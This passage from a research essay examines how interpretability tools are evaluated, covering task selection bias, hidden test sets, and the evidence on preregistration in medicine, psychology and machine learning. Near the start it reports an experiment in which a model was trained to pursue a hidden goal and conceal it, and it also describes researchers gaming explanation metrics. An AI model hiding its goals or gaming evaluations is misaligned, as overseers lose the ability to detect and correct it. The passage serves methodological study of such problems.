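A rival might choose tasks that are impossible, or so artificial that failing them means little. Marks gives an example of the second problem from his own work. He and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and then trained it not to reveal the goal. One tool they tried, fuzzing, adds random noise to a model's activations in the hope that the model will reveal what it would otherwise hide. When they asked the noisy model to explain its odd behaviour, it revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without the noise.

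Marks warned against concluding too much from this poor result. Training the model against disclosure may have given it something like a reflex to avoid the subject, and noise might disrupt a reflex less easily than it would disrupt reasoning about what to say. Fuzzing may therefore work better on secrets that nobody has deliberately protected, though this experiment can't show whether it does. The team also tried only one way of adding the noise.

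Impossible tasks are easier to rule out. The organisers can require a rival to show that at least one method passes each task, even if that method uses information the tool lacks. Chaudhary and Geiger's test meets this condition, because DAS could change a city's country without changing its continent. MIB's carrying task doesn't meet it, so when every method fails, we can't tell whether the methods are inadequate or the task is impossible.

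### The people who need the tool

The people who will use a tool usually care more about whether it works than about which method wins. Suppose a hospital's X-rays of pneumonia all come from one site and its X-rays of healthy lungs all come from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the site instead of the disease. The hospital would be happy with any solution, including better data if it could get them. Letting users choose the tasks therefore removes the authors' bias towards their own method. But users tend to ask for help with problems they have already noticed, and a safety tool may be most valuable for problems they haven't.

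In a large AI company, the people who need the tools and the people who build them may work on the same team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, describes a move in this direction. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards solving problems it thinks are essential for artificial general intelligence to go well. It cannot test a tool on AI systems that do not exist yet, so it measures progress on proxy tasks, which are present-day problems that stand in for future ones.

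The team also chooses its problems "according to our comparative advantage". This is a sensible way to divide up research, since interpretability researchers should work on problems where they have something to add. But it favours problems that suit their tools, so the results are a poor guide to how often those tools help. A proxy task chosen by the team that builds the tool can therefore introduce a new streetlight bias, even if the task is obviously relevant to safety.

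Streetlight bias is a greater risk for successes than for failures. DeepMind's researchers tested SAEs on harmful requests, a task they thought would suit SAEs, but the SAEs did worse than an ordinary probe. This was more informative than a failure on a task picked by a sceptic. If the SAEs had done better, readers would have needed results from another task, preferably one the team had not picked, before expecting the same elsewhere.

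Marks has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks researchers have shown "bad judgement" in choosing downstream tasks, because they picked ones where interpretability was never likely to be especially useful. He would rather they worked on problems where something prevents the usual approach of collecting data and training on it, as with the X-rays. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to problems like the X-ray one.

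Taken literally, this advice would lead to streetlight bias, but researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing a type of problem rather than a particular example. For instance, someone who had never seen an SAE could define the class "classification problems in which a misleading cue runs through all the training data". The bias returns if the tool's developers then pick the one dataset in that class on which they know the tool works.

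Another objection is that a practical test may measure the wrong thing. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about a model and one for whether they improved a chosen metric. The pragmatic approach is supposed to keep both, but Yogesh worries that in practice only the metric will count. SHIFT shows that this worry is reasonable. Its 93% accuracy was a good result on the metric, but it did not show that the SAE had revealed anything more than a list of gendered words would. A team could keep both scoreboards by recording a prediction about the model's internals alongside the pass mark for the practical task, and reporting the two results separately.

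Deadlines influence the choice of task too. A team can plant a hidden behaviour and find out within weeks whether its tool detects it, but may need years to learn whether the tool would catch a fault that developed on its own.

### How a fixed list goes wrong

A well-chosen list of tasks still becomes less useful as people work on it, even if nobody cheats. Researchers try several versions of a method and publish the one that scores best, and the next team starts from there. After enough rounds, the field has fitted its methods to the list. A list can also become too easy. The best methods already score 0.00 on MIB's two familiar tasks in Llama, so those tasks can't show whether the next method is better.

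Researchers can sometimes raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Two common measures from the ERASER benchmark test explanations that highlight the most important words in a text. If the explanation is good, deleting those words should change the model's answer a lot, and keeping only those words should change it very little. In 2024, Hsia and colleagues greatly improved both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. A text with most of its words missing looks different from an ordinary text, so they could make the model treat the two differently. They also defeated EVAL-X, a set of measures meant to prevent such tricks, with a method that hid the answer in its choice of words to highlight.

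Scores on a safety benchmark can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that results on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability. A similar problem could affect tests of interpretability tools that rely on a language model, for example to label features or investigate a suspicious model. If a team switches to a stronger language model and the success rate rises, the tool may have contributed nothing. To check, the team should give the baseline the same stronger model.

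A fixed list of attacks will also overstate how well a defence works, because real attackers adapt to the defence.

### Hidden tests, new tasks and random draws

The simplest protection is to keep the test data private. Researchers who submit a method to MIB can practise on public data, but the organisers score it on a private set. For the Mary and John task, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public ones, which exposes a method fitted to particular names. This does not show how the method would do on another kind of sentence, so hiding the examples does little to correct a biased choice of task.

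Hidden tests also leak information whenever somebody sees a score. The AIMO organisers run entries without internet access, limit how many each team can submit, and forbid extra labelled examples of the types of change in the final validation set. But they also planned a leaderboard that shows scores on the hidden problems in real time. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a method that is right 69% of the time. If the versions made independent errors and the 240 cases were independent, the highest-scoring version would score on average about 5.6 points above its true accuracy. Similar versions make similar errors, so the real inflation would probably be smaller. The organisers could remove it by using a second hidden set only once, after the deadline.

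Replacing the tasks from time to time helps limit how much methods are tuned to them, and Mueller and colleagues intend to keep extending MIB partly for this reason. When new tasks are added, somebody should rerun the old methods on them. If every method does worse by about the same amount, the new tasks are probably just harder. If the scores of methods developed on the old tasks drop much more than the others, tuning is the more likely explanation. The AIMO programs make it easy to produce new versions of a problem, but a new kind of problem still requires a mathematician.

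Neither measure shows how often a tool would help someone with a new problem. To estimate this, the evaluators need to state which population of tasks they care about and draw from it at random. Suppose a company recorded 600 complaints in the past six months that its chatbot misled a customer. The company could publish its rule for what counts as a misleading answer, then randomly pick 60 complaints for the test and another 30 for practice. A tool succeeds on a complaint if it corrects that kind of answer without making a set of good answers worse. If it succeeds on half of the 60, the company can expect it to fix about half of all such complaints, give or take roughly 13 percentage points.

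This arrangement lets each group do what it is best placed to do. The people who need the tool define the population, and the tasks are drawn from it at random. Rivals get a few weeks to nominate baselines, which might have helped the SHIFT team. The authors set the pass mark and commit to reporting all 60 results. They should learn about the population early so that they can build a tool for it, but they should not see the 60 test complaints until they have finished the tool.

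The record contains only the misleading answers that customers noticed. To test whether the tool can catch the others, the company would also need a red team to plant faults that nobody has complained about and keep them secret from the authors.

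## Has preregistration worked in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers have rarely preregistered their work, so the direct evidence is little more than two workshops, a study of six PhD students and a few experiments from 2026. Medicine and psychology have much more experience with preregistration.

### Heart trials and psychology papers

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. To register, they had to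 name their main outcome, so they could no longer measure several outcomes and present the most successful as the main one.

This comparison does not prove that registration caused the fall, because other things changed over the same period. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations. For example, about 60% of the trials in each period compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which suggests that researchers may have had fewer good treatments to test. The number of trials that found a significant reduction in deaths from any cause also fell, from five to at most one, even though that outcome is hard to redefine after the fact. This difference is small enough to be chance. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before 2000, the year the database opened, so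 their researchers must have registered them partway through.

Comparing outcomes within the later trials is more informative. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. They could have reported those 12 trials as successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. The makers of an interpretability tool have a similar freedom when they can choose the task.

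The best-known figures from psychology come from Scheel and colleagues (2021), who found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". They did not match the two groups by topic. Researchers may also prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. And because journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results, they publish failures that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

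*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 non-preregistered studies from the same years that cited similar work. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Filing a plan may therefore change little unless someone also reviews it and promises to publish the results whatever they are.

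### Two workshops at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers tried the stronger version first. After a small computer vision trial in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues announced a NeurIPS workshop that would review papers before their authors had any results (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). They thought reviewers put too much weight on beating the best benchmark score, which led authors to leave out negative results and other groups to waste time repeating the same failures.

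Papers went through two stages. Authors first submitted an argument for their idea and a plan to test it, and reviewers judged both without any results to compare. If the reviewers accepted the plan, the authors ran the experiments and submitted a full paper. In *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2021) explain that the second review in the following year's workshop checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan, and that negative results were welcome.

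The first workshop led to 23 completed papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). At least one plan presented there, on antagonistic agents in games, is not among them. In 2021 the organisers accepted ten plans and gave their authors about six months from acceptance to finish the work. Only three of the ten appear in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). One of the missing seven, IteROAR, was about evaluating methods that measure which features matter to a model.

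The other authors may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest. If some stopped because their results were disappointing, the format did not solve the problem it was designed for. But anyone can see that seven accepted plans have no results in the proceedings, whereas readers usually never learn that an ordinary abandoned project existed.

The organisers learned that they could run the whole process and that people wanted to take part. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 workshop a successful pilot and said they had received requests to repeat it. But neither workshop had a comparison group of ordinary papers, so we cannot tell from them whether the format made results more reliable. The workshop does not seem to have continued after 2021, as dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists proceedings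 for 2020 and 2021 only.

### Forms for language research and prediction

Ordinary preregistration is easier to organise because it needs no reviewers. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it for natural language processing in *Preregistering NLP research*. They searched the field's main archive for the term and found four papers, two that mentioned the practice and two that shared their own preregistration.

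They drew up questions for different kinds of study. For an experiment, authors would state which data they will use and why, how they will measure success, and which settings they will try. For an error analysis, they would state what mistakes they expect and how they will choose the outputs to examine. The error-analysis questions would also help with cherry-picked examples in interpretability, because a team that has said how it will sample an SAE's features cannot quietly replace the sample with the features that look best.

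*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows why keeping test data separate from training data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, isn't enough. Suppose researchers want to know how well they can predict the sharing of social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many and it can nearly always answer no. The same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Researchers who tried both tasks on their training data could publish the first as a success and drop the second without misusing the test data.

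Their form has two parts. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome they will predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they record its details, say whether they have already looked at the test data, and list any changes to the first part. They can therefore change their minds about the problem, but readers will know that they did.

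Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to settle on one approach before training a model. The researchers thought that without the form, several students would probably have tried predicting both a category and a number, then kept whichever scored better. The form also had a drawback, because one student later thought of a better way to fill in missing answers but kept to the original plan.

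All but one of the students saw benefits in preregistration. But when asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three of them, half the group, described reusing the test data, which would make the final score look too good unless they reported the reuse. They had just filled in a form meant to prevent this and still did not see the problem. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were there to give reminders, so it shows how people might misunderstand the form but not how much the form improves results.

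### One question, 2,430 experiments

Two papers from 2026 concern experiments in which language models take the place of people. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to estimate higher after seeing a high number and lower after seeing a low one. Anchoring is one of the most reliable findings about human judgment, so it is a reasonable effect to look for in language models.

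Vaccaro ran the experiment in every combination of the following choices:

- nine models from three families
- three kinds of instruction, such as asking the model to act like a person
- three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer
- three ways of mentioning the anchor
- five questions
- keeping or removing extreme answers

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. Vaccaro scored each on an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if answers move towards the anchor, and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. Researchers could conclude that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, depending on which versions they reported.

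Reporting several models would not prevent this. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine models and 270 combinations of the other choices, so a researcher reporting three models under the same conditions could choose from 22,680 versions. Some would give "consistent evidence" across three models for a conclusion that most of the others contradict.

The range exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the extremes of 2,430 noisy results will be far apart even if most of them agree. Some differences may also be real, since some models may be easier to anchor than others. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and doesn't claim to have settled whether models show anchoring. The experiment shows how much freedom researchers have when each extra attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

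Vaccaro's list of choices that researchers can exploit includes picking tasks on which the model behaves as they expect, which is close to streetlight bias. The template that Vaccaro proposes would also suit a test of an interpretability tool:

| What the template asks for | What a team testing an SAE might write |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings and limits on computing | One named model and one named SAE, with 20 trial settings per edit for every method |
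| Every prompt, word for word | The full list of prompts, including those for the prompting baseline |
| The history of pilot tests | We tried 14 edits last month and 9 worked; none of them is in the test |
| The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | The share of edits that succeed, compared edit by edit with fine-tuning |
| What to do with refusals and unusable answers | Count them as failures |
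| Every variation planned as a check on robustness | Three models, with results from all three |
| Rules for changing the plan partway through | If the unedited model fails more than half of the practice prompts, use the backup list |
| Which analyses are exploratory | Looking for patterns in the edits that fail |
| What the team will share, and a statement that the test has not begun | All outputs and code |

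Vaccaro also suggests that researchers who can't justify choosing one version of an experiment over another should register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results.

Some economists see little point in preregistering very cheap experiments. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published version will reproduce its result but won't reveal the versions the authors dropped.

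Vaccaro is less convincing on whether preregistration has already worked elsewhere. The paper cites van den Akker and colleagues among the evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but they found neither.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

A researcher who uses a language model to label data can try many prompts, find one that gives the desired answer and only then file a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make this harder:

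1. The researcher develops the whole procedure on current models.
2. The researcher files a plan that fixes the prompts, settings and analysis, and says which future models would be eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the procedure on that model and reports the result.

A researcher cannot tune a prompt to an unreleased model. The rule for choosing the model has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. The rule can include minimum standards, such as a benchmark score, but only if they are set in advance.

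Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, a model classified 100 peer reviews as written by AI or by humans. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day on which the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher could claim that AI-written reviews were common, or that a diet introduced between the two days had worked.

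They tried 11 set-ups, which varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model judged one item at a time or ten. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. They then checked whether the same set-up would also have worked on the next model to come out:

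*mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / hacks that worked on the current model*

They counted a hack only if there was a later model to try it on, and they skipped models that gave no usable answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged ten reviews at a time, it labeled 13% of them AI-written. The next model labeled none, so waiting for it would have stopped this hack. Claude Opus 4.6 had labeled 3% AI-written with the same set-up. The next model after Opus 4.6 was Sonnet 4.6, so waiting would have made that false result look stronger.

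| | Hacks that worked | Hacks that failed on the next model | Mitigation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and preregistered the test in the last row. They filed their plan on 25 March 2026, after testing the models that were already out, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Only one of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, worked on Grok. This is encouraging, but it is based on only seven cases from a single pair of models. Those cases are also included in the totals in the first two rows, so the preregistered test can't be added to them as separate evidence.

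### How much did waiting help?

For the food diaries, 53% is a low threshold, since a model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable scores for this task (24%) reached it, compared with 27% among the set-ups that had hacked the previous model. A successful hack was therefore almost no help in predicting the result on the next model, probably because most of the "hacks" were luck.

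This supports the protocol in one way, since a researcher who picked a set-up because it was lucky would lose most of the advantage on a new model. But waiting for a new model does not fix a weak statistical test, and a researcher who used the 53% threshold would still get a false result about a quarter of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that the usual 5% significance level would require a score of 59%. Only two of the 184 scores were that high, and neither hack reached 59% on the next model.

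Luck explains less of the result for the peer reviews. About 12% of all usable scores were high enough to count as a hack, compared with 26% of the scores that followed a successful hack. Some set-ups seem to have biased more than one model in the same direction, and waiting is less effective against this kind of bias.

The researchers also considered a more cunning opponent, who chose either the set-up with the highest score on the current model or the one that had worked most often so far. The mitigation rate was still at least 60%, or at least 50% if the opponent used models from only one company, although some of these single-company groups were very small. The team also added effects of known size to the food diaries and found that waiting did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect.

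Preregistration protects against hacking because researchers must choose a set-up before the model appears. Using a newer model without preregistering would not have the same benefit. Four of the six models released after the plan could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 set-ups, so a researcher who was free to search would often have found one that worked. The protection also depends on filing only one plan. If each hack has a 27% chance of surviving and the chances are independent, a researcher who secretly filed five plans and reported the best would succeed 79% of the time.

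### Would this work for an interpretability tool?

An interpretability team could name its tasks now and test its tool on the next suitable model to be released. Most interpretability tools need access to a model's weights, so the model would have to be publicly downloadable. The team might commit to using the first model with 5 to 15 billion parameters from any of four named developers, attempting 200 edits drawn at random from CounterFact, and running the same baselines as before.

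For an SAE, this would rule out the most obvious form of streetlight bias. The team could not browse the dictionary for a feature and then choose a task to suit it, because the dictionary would not exist yet. The team would have to train a new SAE on the new model, using the recipe and computing budget set out in the plan. Nobody appears to have tried this with an interpretability tool.

Preregistering a test on the next model would help less with tasks that are easy on every model. Thomas and colleagues rely on lucky prompts often failing on the next model, but a tool's real strengths are more likely to carry over. Most large language models have been trained on a lot of text about the Golden Gate Bridge, so a team that promised to make the next one talk about it would probably succeed. Similarly, the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John was also found in a larger version of GPT-2.

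In the worked example, the tool gives no benefit on average, but the best of twenty tasks appeared to show a gain of 12.5 points. Luck accounted for 2.5 of those points, and the other 10 were a real advantage on that task. Suppose that half of the variance in this advantage is specific to one model and half is shared by all models. Waiting for the next model and testing the same task on it would remove the luck and half of the real advantage. The expected gain would still be 5 points, so the tool would look useful. If the team also drew the task at random, the expected gain would be zero, which matches the tool's average benefit. Testing on a new model is therefore useful alongside a random draw of tasks, but it is a poor replacement for the draw.

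It would also be slower and more expensive than in the original experiments. Someone who filed a plan on a random day during that study would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model. Suitable models with public weights may appear less often, and training an SAE costs far more than sending 100 prompts. Probes and steering directions would be a better place to start because they are cheaper to build.

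The team would need a rule for what to do if the SAE trains badly. For instance, if the SAE captures less than 65% of the variance in the model's activations, the rule could require the team to report the failure and move on to the next model. Without such a rule, the team might be tempted to decide, after seeing a bad score on the edits, that the training had gone wrong.

### Leaving room for surprises

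Researchers often object that they don't know what to look for until they have looked. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote of their own applied work that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". The objection is serious in interpretability, which has gained a lot from surprises. Wang and colleagues did not expect other attention heads to take over when they switched off the ones that copied the name. Google DeepMind's team was not looking for flaws in its data when it found the question marks through an SAE feature.

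The usual reply is that preregistration still lets researchers follow any surprise, as long as they label the work exploratory and test the finding separately before treating it as established. One student in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that preregistration would have prevented an earlier project that led to important insights about how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) behave. The student then realised that the project had been exploratory and would not have needed a plan.

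For example, DeepMind's team could report its discovery about question marks as a surprise, then preregister a second study. Someone else would plant one misleading cue in each of 30 datasets, and two groups would look for the cues, one with an SAE and the other with an ordinary probe. Either result would be informative, and the team would not have needed to predict the original discovery.

Limited evidence suggests that registered reports are no less original than other papers. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience as more rigorous than 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and about as novel and creative. But they could judge only finished papers, so the comparison would miss any discoveries that researchers didn't make because they were following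 a plan.

A more practical weakness of labelling is that a team can explore in private, find the tasks its tool does well on, and file a plan that lists only those tasks. The confirmatory test would then follow the plan but be nearly certain to succeed. Vaccaro's template includes the pilot history for this reason, but a team could deliberately leave it out or forget most of what it had tried.

Secretly running many experiments and registering only the one that worked is a much worse problem in machine learning than in medicine. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than $500,000 a year, so nobody could run twenty to find one that worked, but an interpretability researcher can try twenty edits in an afternoon. Even if registration did cause the fall in positive results from heart trials, it might do much less in interpretability unless something else limits researchers'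 choice of tasks.

Drawing the test tasks at random after the team has filed its plan would provide that limit, because the team couldn't learn from private rehearsal which tasks would be chosen.

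## How can a reader check that the tasks were fixed first?

Suppose a team reports that its SAE made 160 of 200 edits, and adds that it chose the edits, the baselines and the pass mark before running anything. The results would look the same if the team had chosen them afterwards. To check the claim, a reader needs:

1. A date that the team could not have altered, from a public register or from somebody outside the team.
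2. A plan precise enough to fail. "We expect the SAE to edit facts well" rules out almost nothing, whereas "the SAE will succeed on at least 70% of these 200 edits" can turn out to be false.
3. The result of every test in the plan, including the failures and any tests the team never ran.
4. An account of what the team had already tried when it wrote the plan.

### What a hash proves

Researchers often freeze a plan by publishing its hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. A common kind, SHA-256, is usually written as 64 letters and digits, whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A team can publish the hash now, keep the plan secret, and release the plan later with the results. If a reader recalculates the hash and it matches, the plan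 has not changed since the hash was published. This suits tests that depend on keeping something secret, such as a list of faults hidden in a model.

The guarantee depends on the kind of hash. With MD5, an older kind that some researchers still use, people can make two different files with the same hash, so a dishonest team could prepare two plans and choose between them later.

Even a good hash contains no date. A team could write its plan after seeing the results and hash it in under a second, so the date has to come from wherever the team published the hash. A team could also deposit the hashes of twenty plans, each for a different task, and release only the plan that worked. Readers could catch this only if they could see all of the team's deposits.

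### Who recorded the date?

Dates on a team's own computer are the weakest evidence, because the team can change them, even by accident. For one experiment in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), the researchers saved their plan on a shared drive 4 hours and 52 minutes before the result. They later added the outcome to the same file, which overwrote the date, and they warn that nobody can now recheck the interval.

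*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) also relies on local file dates, for 16 planning documents. The researchers published the documents and their hashes, but they acknowledge that a later deposit "cannot prove when a document was written". They also searched their logs of 1,504 earlier sessions with AI models for the names of the two benchmarks they used. Only two sessions mentioned either one, and both concerned an unrelated manuscript. This is a serious attempt to show that they had not secretly tried the benchmarks beforehand, though they kept the logs themselves.

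Many researchers use Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each saved version, or commit, incorporates the hash of the one before it, so changing an old version changes the hash of every later one. But Git takes the date from the author's computer, where the author can set it to any time. A reader therefore needs the hosting company's record of when the commit arrived. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of probes used as safety filters, reports that 83 of its 88 predictions have a commit dated before the result, two do not, and three have times that cannot be compared. The study's repository is private, so a reader has to ask the researchers for the host's record.

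Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report that they froze their first study at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026. They recorded the time and the plan's hash in a commit, so a reader checking the time still needs the host's record of when that commit arrived. They registered their fourth study publicly on the Open Science Framework (OSF), but failed to commit some of the required hashes before the first replication run. They therefore report all of that study's results as descriptive and do not claim to have confirmed or refuted a hypothesis.

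Other researchers made checking easier. For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), they uploaded the frozen files to a public GitHub repository, where the activity log records dates independently. Their software also blocked the next stage if the frozen code had changed. For *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), the researchers registered one part of the plan on OSF before a pilot and another before the main test, four days later. A program read the main test's settings directly from the pilot's results, so the researchers could learn from the pilot openly.

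Public registration lets readers check only the parts of a study that researchers registered. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) has four dated OSF entries for its first version, but the timing of its follow-up experiments is documented only in private records.

A team can also fix in advance the rule for choosing its tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims about models that developers have shrunk to save computing. The researchers fixed the rules for including a claim before they calculated how well the evidence could support any of the claims. They also disclosed the contact they had with the data before registration.

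### Twenty-nine predictions about plus and minus signs

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) fixed their plans for a large interpretability study in advance. They studied errors in which a language model gets the numbers right but a plus or minus sign wrong. They looked for the layers responsible in five open models, on two tasks: computing 4×4 determinants and integrating by parts.

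They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and pass marks, and held back 2,253 new ones for the test. To steer a model, they calculated the direction *d̂*, of length one, that separates minus from plus in the model's output weights. They then changed a layer's output *h* to

*h_new = h − α(h·d̂)d̂*

When *α* is 1, this removes the part of *h* that lies along the direction. When *α* is 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size.

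Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, the team froze six plans in Git, one for each model and an extra one for Llama's integration problems. They saved the held-back cases and the chosen layers with each plan. They made six predictions for each model, such as that it would settle on the sign in its last layers, and that steering would change the sign while a random push of the same size would not. Here are some of the pass marks:

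| Model | Prediction | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Settles on the sign late | At least 60% of errors | 79.2% | Pass |
| Mistral | Steering changes wrong signs | At least 20% of determinant errors | 57.5% | Pass |
| Phi | Steering changes almost nothing | At most 10% of errors | 4.1% | Pass |
| Mistral | Settles on the sign late, in integration | At least 60% of errors | 55.7% | Near miss |
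| Gemma | Settles on the sign late | At least 50% of errors on each task | 42.9% and 39.7% | Near miss |
| Qwen | Plus and minus cases differ in a stated direction at layers 75 and 78 | The stated direction | The opposite direction | Miss |

The team scored 29 predictions, leaving out one for Gemma that had no pass mark, and 23 passed. They call five of the six failures near misses and the other a miss. Four of the near misses were for Gemma, and the team blames these on their frozen choice of layers, which turned out not to be the best. They could have switched to better layers after seeing the new results, but they kept the frozen ones and reported the failures.

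They also published enough detail for a reader to question the total. One of the 23 passes is the steering test on Llama, which they added after the freeze and labelled exploratory. Another is the test of whether Phi settles on the sign late. Phi reached 92.2% on integration, short of the 95% mark, but its plan allowed them to judge integration and determinants together. Mistral also passed on determinants and fell short on integration, and they scored that as a near miss. Leaving out the Llama test and scoring Phi as they scored Mistral would give 21 passes out of 28, or 75% instead of 79%. The total also omits the separate plan for Llama's integration problems, where the results met 11 of 12 pass marks.

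The label "near miss" is generous too. In one of Gemma's near misses, a layer's contribution had to be above zero and was −0.353. The main text also lists the layers they froze for Gemma as 58 and 60, while the appendix with the scores lists 55 and 58. A reader can compare both with the original plan, which is in a public repository.

The team chose the tasks and models themselves, and the freeze did not limit that choice. They picked sign errors partly because a single wrong symbol is "an unusually clean target for circuit analysis", much as Wang and colleagues picked the sentences about Mary and John. The held-back cases were new examples of the same two tasks, so they protect against a lucky result but not against a favourable choice of task. Even the successful prediction that Phi would resist steering mainly tested whether a pattern would hold in more examples, because the team had set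 the pass marks using the first 1,000 cases.

An earlier benchmark by Agarwal and others sorts models' mistakes in linear algebra into ten types, and four of these, including sign errors, are slips in carrying out a calculation. The team could have run a wider test by freezing its method and then trying it on the three besides sign errors.

### Testing a rule found by accident

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows how to follow up a discovery made after looking at the data. Researchers often ask one language model to explain an SAE feature and another to score the explanation. In a common version of the test, the scorer sees short texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen investigated whether the way these texts are built reveals the answers.

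In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, texts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that used only the number of marked tokens, and not the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that were given the explanations averaged 0.838.

The counting rule required the number of marks in the inactive texts as an input. After seeing the data, Chen found another rule that did not need this number and scored 0.905. Chen marked the result as post hoc, froze the new rule and preregistered a test on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902 on those features, against 0.844 for the language models, so its earlier success did not come from searching for a rule that fit the original data.

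Chen drew the features at random, which protects better against favourable examples than Agarwal and colleagues' choice of two tasks. But nearly all the stored tests came from one SAE, the only one Chen found with enough of them. Chen also lists the analyses that were not preregistered and discloses a pilot on 40 neurons for a separate experiment, whose result held up without those neurons. However, Chen had not released the preregistration file when the paper appeared. Until it is public, readers cannot compare the original rules with the reported ones, as they can for the sign-error study.

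A precise rule can still miss the problem it is meant to detect. Chen fixed a rule in advance for deciding whether the flaw had distorted the ranking of features, and applying it showed no proof of harm. But when Chen planted a clue in half of 43 features, the rule did not detect harm in any of 200 trials. Before freezing a plan, a team should check how often its rule detects a planted problem. If it rarely does, a later result of no harm gives little reassurance.

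### What the new standards ask for

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems. They worry that developers can report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well. They note that recent reports from some of the largest developers include very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others.

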